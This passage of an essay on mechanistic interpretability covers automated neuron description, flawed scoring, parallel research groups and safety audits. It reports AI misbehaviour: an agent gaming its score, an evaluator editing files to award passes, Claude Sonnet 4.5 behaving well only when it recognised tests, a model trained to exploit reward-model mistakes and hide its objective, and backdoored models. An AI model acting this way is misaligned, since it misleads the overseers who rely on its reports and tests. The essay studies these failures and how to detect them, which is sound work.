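Still, those hours can produce findings that people would not have guessed. The team gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found such plans in about half of the poems it examined.

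A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and nobody can spend hours analysing every few dozen. Anthropic expected to need better methods to analyse text this long, and perhaps AI help to interpret the results.

### A sum for one model

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.33 million neurons. If a person spent one hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year, describing them all would take 665 years. A large company could plausibly pay 665 people to finish in a year, but it would be expensive, and the company would probably have released another model by then. Describing each neuron's positive and negative poles separately would double the work.

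The result would also be only a list of parts. The model has roughly 870 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and spending one second on each would take about 120,000 working years.

AI greatly reduces the first of these figures. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. During a research programme in late 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne built a more thorough agent that cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The table applies these prices to Gemma's neurons, assuming a neuron costs about as much to describe as a feature.

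| Who writes the descriptions | Price of each | Price of 1.33 million |
|---|---|---|
| People, at an assumed $50 an hour | $50 | $66.5 million |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $520,000 to $2.3 million |
| AI methods before EleutherAI's | $0.13 | $177,000 |
| EleutherAI's method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 | $7,500 |
| EleutherAI's method with Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $1,150 |

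So a university group could afford a simple description of every neuron, and a company could afford to have an agent investigate each one. Describing all 870 billion pairs would cost about $750 million even at the lowest price in the table, so an agent would first have to pick out the pairs that matter.

### From describing neurons to running experiments

OpenAI introduced the basic procedure for automated interpretability in 2023. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) recounts, it has three steps. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes an explanation. Given only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation at every token of new text. Finally, a program compares the predictions s with the real activations a, using the correlation

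score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where ā and s̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Predicting half the true value at every token still scores 1, because only the pattern counts.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or higher. Scores were lower for neurons in larger models. OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations described what accompanies a neuron's activity, not how the network produces or uses it.

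*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presented a program that automates the search for circuits by running the patching experiments needed to find which components a behaviour depends on. People still had to choose the behaviour and the examples, and work out what each component was doing.

In both cases the program followed fixed steps. An agent can decide what to try next. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent investigates a feature much as a person would:

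1. It collects passages where the feature is strongly active, others where it is weakly active, and the words that the feature makes more likely.
2. It proposes a description.
3. It writes new text to test the description. Some sentences should activate the feature and some should not. Others come in pairs that differ in one detail, or are awkward cases meant to break the description.
4. It can strengthen or weaken the feature while the model is writing, to see what changes.
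5. It asks for a score, revises the description and tries again.

One feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate it, and worked out that the feature responded to recorded evidence. A program that only reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly cannot detect this kind of mistake.

Agents can also describe neurons that have several functions. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's activations into groups, has an agent draft a description of each group, and scores each description on text the agent has not seen. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used also ran experiments.

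Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of working out what each component does in six circuits that people had already analysed. In each round the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied its latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, though rarely all of them. But the same model did about as well when given a standard set of results in a single request.

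That comparison may underrate the agent, because the published explanations it is scored against are flawed. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but in a broader sample of text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this and disagreed with the label would lose marks.

Claude also knew one of the answers already. When the team asked it about the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, it listed the circuit's heads and what they do without running any experiments. It had not mentioned recognising the task during its analysis. To test how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed increasing amounts of random noise into its experimental results. Claude's accuracy held up at first, then fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70% of the results, so memory may have helped but can't alone explain its performance.

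Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of attention heads without an answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the team scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how well it put interchangeable heads together. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The test can also compare groupings of heads that no person has studied, but it doesn't check whether the written descriptions are right.

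### Scores that favour worse explanations

Goodfire, where every researcher uses AI tools daily, expects that people will soon be able to make models predictably more interpretable just by using more computing power. This would greatly change the cost of full reverse-engineering. But it requires a score that rises only when explanations improve, and the scores in common use can rise even when explanations don't improve.

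Parkhamchuk and Payne first examined 50 feature descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used tool for describing features, and found serious faults in 19 (38%). Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the preceding text when the feature's real role was to predict the next word. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were simply wrong. If descriptions of Gemma's neurons failed at the same rate, about half a million of the 1.33 million would have serious, unidentified faults.

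Their agent was supposed to fix this, but on 27 features it averaged 81.6%, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts who investigated the features carefully averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on one of the tests. A person noticed that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", but this more accurate description scored 59%.

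Parkhamchuk and Payne think the extra detail made the descriptions harder for the AI judge to apply. The strongest activations often follow a simple pattern, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much messier, so a description that covers them needs qualifications. They also suspect that many of the features have no tidy meaning, which would limit any method's score.

The agent adapted to the scoring. In one investigation it tried 45 rewordings of a description for a 2% improvement, without running any more experiments. It rarely used its tool for strengthening and weakening features, because the results didn't raise the score. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became increasingly like Delphi's.

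Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different weakness in fuzzing, a common test in which an AI judge sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the description. In passages where the feature is active, the software marks the words that activate it strongly. In the others, it marks arbitrary words. On Neuronpedia, a public site that stores such tests, passages with arbitrary marks averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in passages where the feature was active.

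A rule that only counts the marks can therefore do very well without the description. With the two kinds of passage weighted equally, the rule was right 96.9% of the time and the AI judges 83.8%. Chen had built into the rule how many marks to expect in the inactive passages. A version without that information still scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the judges. On a much smaller set of tests for a Gemma model, Chen couldn't tell whether this version beat the judges.

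The AI judges don't seem to have relied on the trick, because the one that Chen rescored did about as well without it. Chen also didn't show that published comparisons rank methods in the wrong order. But the finding means that a high score alone is poor evidence that a description is accurate. Chen recommends reporting each score alongside the best result that a rule can get without reading the description. Another useful check is to give the judge a description of a different feature. When this was done on text without these clues, the average correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so the judge was using the descriptions.

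Both agents described above ran on 2025 models. Agents built on newer models should run better experiments and handle complicated descriptions better. But a more capable agent will also be better at finding whatever raises its score, so researchers will still need better tests.

### An agent that reruns the research

Interpretability papers make claims about code and data, so an evaluator can check them by running the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent to do this. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, repeats the experiments without seeing the original report, and tests whether the findings hold for other models or data.

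The team tested the evaluator on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. The standard was strict because the evaluator examined each project three times and a single failure counted. Many problems were ordinary, such as missing software packages or tables of numbers with the wrong dimensions.

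Other faults undermined the conclusions. One AI-written report claimed strong support for its circuit, although the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong answer. Another project reported an important circuit, but removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third tested its circuit on just the first 20 examples without saying so. The human projects also had faults. One was missing the code for several reported experiments.

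Human experts checked the same projects and found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of these and found 51 others that the experts had missed. The experts were better at noticing some misleading claims, such as when an effect was reported for a whole task but came from only one part of it. They took 2.2 hours per project on average. The agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-written projects and about an hour for those written by people.

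The full agent, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that could only read agreed about 45% of the time. The experts were three of the paper's authors, with only one checking each project, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that having an AI model only read a convincing write-up is a poor way to check it.

### Trusting an AI's account of another AI

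Writing descriptions of neurons now takes so little human time that checking them can easily take more. At one minute each, a person would need 11 working years to read the descriptions of Gemma's 1.33 million neurons, and a minute is too short to discover that a description mentioning "so far" should also have included "thus far". Having AI do the checking saves that time, but then people are relying on one AI system to check another's description of a third.

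AI systems might share blind spots, repeat what they remember from published research, or misreport what they find. In early trials, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes edited a project's files, against its instructions, so that it could award a pass. The team then blocked it from changing the files and tracked any edits. Editing the files was a fairly crude failure, and people noticed it, but a capable model could deliberately hide something about a network by writing a plausible description that omits it.

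If a description of a network makes predictions, people can test it without trusting whoever wrote it. For example, if it implies that suppressing a feature will change "rabbit" to "habit" in the network's output, anyone can suppress the feature and check. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels before running such experiments, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. AI agents could follow the same rule. Someone other than the agent should choose the tests, because an agent could choose easy ones for itself. A simple program or an older, well-understood model could score the results.

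People can also check a random sample of the descriptions. One person spending an hour on each of 400 descriptions would finish in about ten weeks and could estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to decide whether a method is generally reliable.

Checking a random sample of 400 neurons is not enough to find a rare danger. If 13 of the 1.33 million neurons had a harmful function that their descriptions omitted, the sample would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one of them. Tests on ordinary text could also miss them. People would make better use of their limited hours by concentrating on descriptions that fail a prediction, neurons that different agents disagree about, and text likely to bring out dangerous behaviour.

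## Would many research groups working in parallel help?

No team has time to check everything that AI agents write about a large network, and a team that relies on one AI model may miss whatever that model misses. More research groups would have more time for checking, and they would probably disagree with each other more often than copies of one model do.

In 2025, Amodei called for more groups to work on interpretability, which he thought was more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community took part. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give it more resources, and he told academics and independent researchers that it resembles basic science and that many parts of it need little computing power. He especially wanted neuroscientists to join, since collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than from a brain.

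### How many people already do this

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed Nanda for its podcast in 2025. He thought the field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. A September 2025 count found about 122 full-time staff at ten organisations that mainly do interpretability, roughly a fifth of the staff at organisations devoted to technical AI safety. Anthropic had about 40 of them and Goodfire 29, while half of the ten organisations had five people or fewer. The true total was higher, because the count listed Google DeepMind and OpenAI under other headings and missed many academics.

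An AI model sorted the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019 and classed 657 as interpretability work relevant to AI safety. That is only about 1.2% of the total, but more than any other area of AI safety had. The model read only titles and abstracts, and much interpretability research appears in blog posts and company reports instead of conference papers.

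Amodei complained that universities sometimes resist the field. He was concerned by reports that a major conference had rejected a popular interpretability workshop on what seemed to be a pretext. AI safety research in general has still grown quickly, from 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from researchers outside the specialist safety organisations.

Charitable funding for AI safety research is more concentrated. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was credited in 120 of the safety papers, and the next charitable funder in 10. Private investors have also put large sums into interpretability. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, the $150 million would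 pay for 300 years of one researcher's work, or about two and a half years of work by all 122 people in the 2025 count.

### Dividing up a network

Some of the work is easy to divide. Ten groups could each describe 133,000 of the 1.33 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model without waiting for the others.

Other work has to happen in order. Gao expects researchers to use what they learn from a readable equivalent of GPT-1 to build a readable GPT-2. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposed a new laboratory that would fully understand one-layer models, then move on to two layers and then four. A second laboratory couldn't start on the two-layer models right away, because the plan depends on what researchers learn from the one-layer models.

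A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If a share s of a job must be done in sequence and n groups divide the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose the job would take one group ten years. If a fifth of it is sequential, ten groups still need two years for that part, but they can divide the rest and finish it in 0.8 years. The total is 2.8 years, about 3.6 times as fast as one group. However many groups join, the job can't go more than five times as fast.

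| Groups | Time if a fifth is sequential | Time if half is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 | 2.1 years | 5.05 years |
| No limit | 2 years | 5 years |

Nobody knows the real share for interpretability. The history of the modular addition network suggests it can be large. Several teams contributed to the explanation over three years, but they mostly worked one after another, each starting from a gap an earlier team had left.

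The formula also leaves out the work of combining the groups' explanations. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised the possibility that researchers could divide the relevant data into small regions, find a valid explanation for each, and still have no explanation that works for all of it. For example, one group might explain how a model answers questions in English, and another how it writes computer code. Both could be right, but someone would still have to study what happens when a user asks in English for a change to some code. Ten groups would produce 45 pairs of regions to compare, and a hundred would produce 4,950. Most pairs might need little attention if networks are as neatly organised inside as Bushnaq hopes, but they might need much more if the networks leak as Steiner expects.

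### Ten approaches or one approach ten times

Groups that try different approaches don't have to fit their results together, because only one of them needs to succeed. Suppose ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one works is about 65%.

The chance of success can be much lower if the approaches all depend on the same assumption. In the extreme case, they all succeed or fail together, so ten have the same 10% chance as one. A case in between is more realistic. If the shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 20% chance of working when it is, each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one of the ten works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. Adding more approaches that depend on the same assumption could never raise it above 50%.

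Gao's post lists several quite different approaches. Researchers can train networks with few connections, trace circuits as Anthropic does, or split a network's weights into components. They can also use singular learning theory, which might explain why trained networks cope with new data, or computational mechanics, which might explain the geometry of a model's internal beliefs. Few people work on the last two. Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and Simplex, which works on computational mechanics, had about ten people between them in the 2025 count.

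Another commenter on the post thought it "very good" that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were following complementary strategies. The commenter expected the field to progress faster this way than if everyone took the same general approach, provided that both teams kept publishing. Gao replied that this was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's team. The commenter accepted this and hoped that people would "diversify and not converge". The largest companies have arguably converged somewhat since then, as Anthropic's team has joined DeepMind's in favouring nearer-term work.

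### The years of the sparse autoencoder

Between 2023 and 2025, much of the field worked from the same assumption, that a model's concepts correspond to directions that a trained dictionary can find. Amodei says that Anthropic and others arrived at sparse autoencoders in parallel. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then all used them to build large dictionaries. Many of the alternatives that followed, such as transcoders and crosscoders, were related methods based on the same assumption.

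Having several groups work on one method did help. Their parallel discoveries made it less likely that the first results were a fluke, and they improved on one another's techniques. For example, OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had far fewer dead features than the largest one Anthropic had published two weeks earlier, probably in large part because of better training methods.

Repeated attempts also showed how much a tool's success depends on the people using it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one team with a sparse autoencoder easily won the exercise where teams searched a model for a hidden goal. The team's New York member finished before its Pacific coast members had started work, so those members formed a separate team, which did less well. Someone who saw only the first result would have overestimated how fast the tool usually is.

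The disadvantage was that every group had to deal with the same problems, such as reconstruction errors and features that split as dictionaries grew. Improving a dictionary could not show whether they needed one at all. Arora and colleagues later found that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons, partly by measuring them in the wrong place. A small group could probably have discovered this sooner.

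Those years were not entirely wasted. AI models were much worse at describing neurons in 2023, so a team that studied neurons directly might have given up. Dictionaries are also still useful for the residual stream. The shared assumption therefore seems to have been partly right, and the field had made more than one independent bet but fewer than ten.

The start-up Goodfire seriously challenged the consensus. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026. Other groups soon tested parts of that work. Anthropic researchers found further evidence that neurons are readable, but inneratom-ai showed that one of Goodfire's most striking figures depended on leaving out part of the model.

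### What outside groups need

inneratom-ai could check Goodfire's figure because Goodfire had used a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Claude 3 Sonnet study in the same way. Open weights let researchers read activations, alter them and see what happens, which a paid connection to a company's chatbot usually does not.

In February 2026, Goodfire published a guide to collecting activations from an open model with a trillion parameters. Few universities could afford to collect many activations from a model that large, because even those of much smaller models can fill petabytes of storage.

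To find out where a behaviour came from, researchers need the training data as well as the weights and, ideally, copies of the model saved during training. Nanda and colleagues used such copies to discover that the modular addition circuit had formed long before test scores jumped. Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes these materials for its models. In September 2026 it described how Goodfire had used them to predict how further training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes.

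Shared tools save groups from repeating the same preparation. If ten groups had each made their own version of Gemma Scope, they would together have used about one and a half times the computing power it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia lets people look up features and their descriptions without running a model. Decode Research, which maintains this widely used site, had only about two full-time staff in the 2025 count.

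Shared tools can also spread mistakes. Chen found that a simple rule that counts the marked words could pass many of the description tests stored on Neuronpedia. Every group that used those tests to compare methods was exposed to this flaw, even if it worked independently in other ways. Free dictionaries also make it easier to study the models and methods they cover than to try something else, which may have kept the field focused on sparse autoencoders for longer.

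Replication is the cheapest way to find such mistakes, and most of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined had problems with reproducibility. But researchers have little incentive to replicate work when journals and employers prefer new results. A funder could pay one group in ten to repeat the other nine's work.

### Access to the most advanced models

Outside groups have the least access where safety questions are most urgent. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is too late to catch some dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Apollo says the problem arose so early in development that tests of the final version could not have caught it. It wants outside assessors to have the same access as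 employees.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something close to this in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations to work inside the company. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work.

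The access is narrower than many researchers expected. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

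These limits matter less for a team that mainly needs a model's activations than for one investigating how a company makes decisions. Even so, employees could save an interpretability team a lot of time by explaining how a model was trained or describing odd results they have already seen. The arrangement is also available only to chosen partners, so a university group with an unusual idea still has to test it on open models and hope that it works on closed ones.

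### Missing ideas

Extra groups would achieve little if the field's real problem were a shortage of ideas. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from more than a dozen organisations, think existing methods need both conceptual and practical improvements. If a hundred groups applied today's methods to different models, their explanations might all have the same gaps.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts accepts that current approaches may never give researchers the insights they need. He sees this as a reason to look for better approaches and is optimistic that people can find them. Sparse autoencoders partly support his optimism, because the technique existed in signal processing before interpretability researchers adopted it. People who know another field may recognise that one of its tools would help, which is a good argument for Amodei's appeal to neuroscientists.

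But new groups don't automatically choose new questions. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained in 2023 that researchers had studied induction heads because they were easy to study. He also thought researchers mostly explained things that others had already noticed, as with grokking. A young researcher who needs a publication has good reason to choose a popular method and a small model. Gao similarly worries that researchers gain little from extra rigour.

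Funders can change this more easily than individual researchers. They could set aside money for approaches that do not depend on the assumptions behind the popular ones, and judge them over several years. One commenter on Gao's post considers research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. A funder using that standard should expect most of its projects to fail.

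Duplicated work is less of a problem than it seems. Training the same dictionary twice wastes computing power, but repeating an experiment can catch mistakes. If two teams work independently and each has a one in five chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that both do is one in 25. The benefit shrinks if both use the same faulty test or ask the same AI model to judge the results.

### Commercial motives

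Amodei appealed to competitors' self-interest. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability themselves.

Competition of this kind could bring in far more money than charities can offer. It also gives each company a reason to keep its best methods secret, so rivals might spend years rediscovering them. Amodei supports requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would partly remedy the secrecy, because companies could learn from one another even if they kept some technical details private.

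Goodfire's position shows how hard it can be for a research group to stay independent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, and Goodfire's researchers will now work inside OpenAI. Their main audience will be OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting extra help. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down the acquisition because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't acquired.

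If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the number of researchers would have stayed the same, but there would have been one fewer large group able to choose its own questions and publish the answers. Goodfire does benefit from working closely with several AI companies, because it can learn which problems they share. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### Should researchers publish everything?

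The more groups there are, the more their progress depends on publishing. But published findings can help people build more capable AI, as the discovery of induction heads did.

Goodfire's work with Ai2's models has the same double use. A developer who can trace a behaviour to particular training examples can remove harmful behaviour and also find which examples make a model more skilled. Goodfire tested its fixes partly by checking that they preserved the general gains from training.

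People who follow the field disagree about how much such uses influence what researchers study. In an online discussion about Anthropic, three participants gave different views, none with direct evidence. One guessed that the interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would improve the company's models. Another thought the team chose its research almost entirely freely, and that the company influenced those choices mainly through hiring and culture. A third believed the team wanted to make networks better understood but not smarter, but that the company funded the work partly for its possible competitive benefits.

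Some people support interpretability research while accepting that it may speed up AI development. They argue that if developers are going to take the fastest route anyway, research that makes the resulting AI easier to align is worth having, even if that AI arrives sooner. The argument works only if the safety benefit outweighs the lost time.

Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a 2025 submission to the US government, makes a commercial case for openness. Twenty-five years earlier, AOL controlled internet access for millions of people and was worth $350 billion. The companies that overtook it, such as Google, made the open web useful and understandable instead of controlling access. This is a reason to expect openness to succeed in business, but it does little to show whether a particular finding is safe to publish. Google also kept much of its own technology private while depending on a public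 web.

Publishing most interpretability findings seems better than keeping them secret. Interpretability is a small part of machine-learning research, and many other researchers work directly on making models more capable, so an average interpretability paper probably speeds up that work very little. Secrecy prevents outsiders from catching errors and leaves them to repeat finished work. But if a rare finding would make training much more efficient, researchers could reasonably delay publishing it or share it with only a few groups.

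Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers one way to handle such cases. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

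## What interpretability has contributed to alignment so far

By late 2026, companies had published enough about their use of interpretability in safety work for outsiders to judge its results. Interpretability has exposed misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed and helped explain some strange behaviour. Most of these successes needed only a direction in a model's activations, or readable labels for some of the model's parts. In several cases, a simpler method could have found the same problem.

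### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on it, which put a model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The DeepMind team, which uses this case as its main example of useful interpretability, explains that Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

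Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. To make one, researchers record the model's activations on a prompt that looks like a test and on a similar prompt that looks like ordinary use, and subtract:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary)

Most of what the two prompts share cancels out, so v should mainly represent the difference between being tested and not being tested. When the model takes the real tests, the researchers replace its activations h with h − αv, where α sets how much of v they subtract. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

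The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, because changing a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour. Researchers can check for this by applying random vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. Either way, Anthropic learned that it could not rely on the 0% figure.

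Researchers could instead write more realistic tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found that making prompts more realistic reduced signs of test awareness inside a Claude model. But someone has to rewrite every test, and a more capable model may notice subtler clues. One steering vector can be used with a whole set of existing tests. The team also didn't have to work out how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, which would have been a much larger project.

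### Where steering is less reliable

Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. In early experiments with sparse autoencoder features, Anthropic found that features apparently related to gender bias could also change a model's age bias. A neutrality feature reduced bias on nine social dimensions without necessarily doing much harm to the abilities the company tested. A feature's label describes when the feature is active, so researchers can't use the label to predict every effect of changing the feature.

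*Ghost Hunt*, published by Harabor, Ye and colleagues in November 2026, describes a clearer failure. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the direction for refusing requests. That person could also have added a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and a user would have no easy way to tell. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They steered the models along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on catching backdoored models with probes.

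This method worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering vector disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

A direction that detects a behaviour may not control it, just as switching off a smoke alarm doesn't put out the fire. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so researchers who steer a model should read what it writes afterwards.

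Researchers can also steer a model's behaviour with the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. In open-weight models, Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate each one most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and the words that the neuron makes more likely. This method requires interpretable neurons, but it doesn't require labelled examples or tracing a circuit.

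### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, which Amodei cited as evidence that interpretability helps find faults. The company trained a model to exploit mistakes in its reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models supposedly score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also learned to hide its objective of exploiting these mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

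Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the weights and the training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

The result shows that access matters, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability, because a text search of the training data could also have succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents later investigated the same model successfully without needing the training data, which is better evidence that examining the model's internals helped.

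Shone and Dunlap ran a larger audit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of their work, describes 68 versions of language models altered with small add-on sets of weights. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour and ten did not. The hidden behaviours included false beliefs, exploiting loopholes in grading, and assumptions about the user's gender. Some models hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it even when someone guessed correctly.

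Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| The same, plus steering along the direction that the extra training had changed most | 61% |
| The same, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Sixty per cent of the improvement came from the second set of tools, which doesn't use labelled parts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) had already shown that a similar comparison can reveal a lot about what a model was trained on. Researchers run a model on random text before and after extra training, and take the difference between its activations at the first few tokens. When they add this difference to the model's activations, the model writes text that resembles the material used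 in the extra training, even though the random text was unrelated to it.

The neuron readings still revealed behaviours that the simpler tools missed. One model was trained to discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

Shone and Dunlap's explanation is that extra training seems to reuse neurons that already had a role, so an auditor can look for neurons whose behaviour has changed and check what they did in the original model. The pair also tried this on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, and on models that had picked up another model's traits from apparently unrelated text.

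These models are still easy to audit compared with the largest commercial models. The researchers knew what each model was hiding, and Claude Opus 5.5 could use the training instructions to grade the audits. Narrow training also leaves unusually strong traces, while a fault that develops during months of varied training may be spread more thinly. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises a separate study in which audits caught models that sabotaged work openly, but automated agents needed help from people reading the transcripts to catch subtler sabotage.

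### Reading what a model does not write

Auditors usually know that there may be something to find. Anthropic had a less clearly defined problem while developing Claude Opus 4.6, when early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoder to translate the model's activations into written descriptions. The descriptions suggested that the model had picked up subtle, misleading clues about the user and had become fixated, for example, on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the model represented the language it would switch to well before it wrote in it.

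This led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. A developer could have searched the data for mismatched languages without an interpretability tool, and the symptom might have suggested doing so. The descriptions made the search easier by showing what the model was attending to, and nobody had to explain how its layers identified a user's language.

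The method takes far more computing power than a probe, because a full copy of the model has to generate the descriptions. The activations rebuilt from these descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The descriptions can be wrong about details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, so investigators look for repeated themes.

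The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. They returned to the poem about a carrot and a rabbit, replaced the rabbit in one description with a mouse, and turned both the old and new descriptions back into activations. They used the difference between the two as a steering vector, and adding it changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions therefore loosely reflect something the model uses.

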